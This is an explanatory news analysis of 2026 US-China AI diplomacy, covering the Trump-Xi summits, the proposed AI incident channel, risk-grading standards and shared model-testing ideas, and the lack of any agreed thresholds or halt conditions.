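Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. They talked about AI guardrails but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). China announced a new government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement at the time, Asia Society noted.

#### The September summit

The first session of the dialogue took place in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. 央视新闻 (2026), the news service of China's state broadcaster, named Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the two sides. China's Commerce Ministry planned to handle the follow-up through the trade talks as well, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This puts AI into a process that both presidents care about, but neither He Lifeng nor Bessent runs an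 agency that tests models.

At their summit in Washington on September 24 and 25, the two presidents took different positions in public. Xi called for AI to stay under human control. Trump said super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

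The governments then announced that they had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Neither statement, as quoted, contains a threshold, a shared test or a condition for stopping anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

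#### What the November round was supposed to cover

In October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed topics on which the next round of talks might make progress, and they come unusually close to the question of triggers. The account proposed, in text carried by Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the two sides work out common standards for classifying and grading AI risks. It asked what counts as a major risk and which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. The list was a commentator's, based on conversations with people close to the talks, and there is no sign that Washington had accepted it as an agenda.

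Bessent himself gave a narrower description in a speech on November 10. He expected the two sides to share methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to have a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most relevant American statement of the year for a joint trigger, because sharing methods could eventually lead to a common test. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

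The incident channel was still mostly an idea a week later. It was unclear from public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a definition of a serious incident, each government can decide for itself whether it has anything to report.

#### What came out of Shenzhen

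Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account contains nothing about thresholds, shared tests or a halt.

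The clearest reported result was the understanding on military decisions, which concerns how armed forces use AI, not how companies train it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears neither in the Chinese account nor in Bessent's reported remarks after the trip. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

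It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted the summit as that round. In a November 24 commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described the next exchange as set for November. Neither government appears to have published results from a separate session by early December.

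Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but said it works only after something has gone wrong. He proposed that the two governments next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. That would bring them closer to a shared test, although a halt to training would need an even earlier one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they must also address unfinished tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
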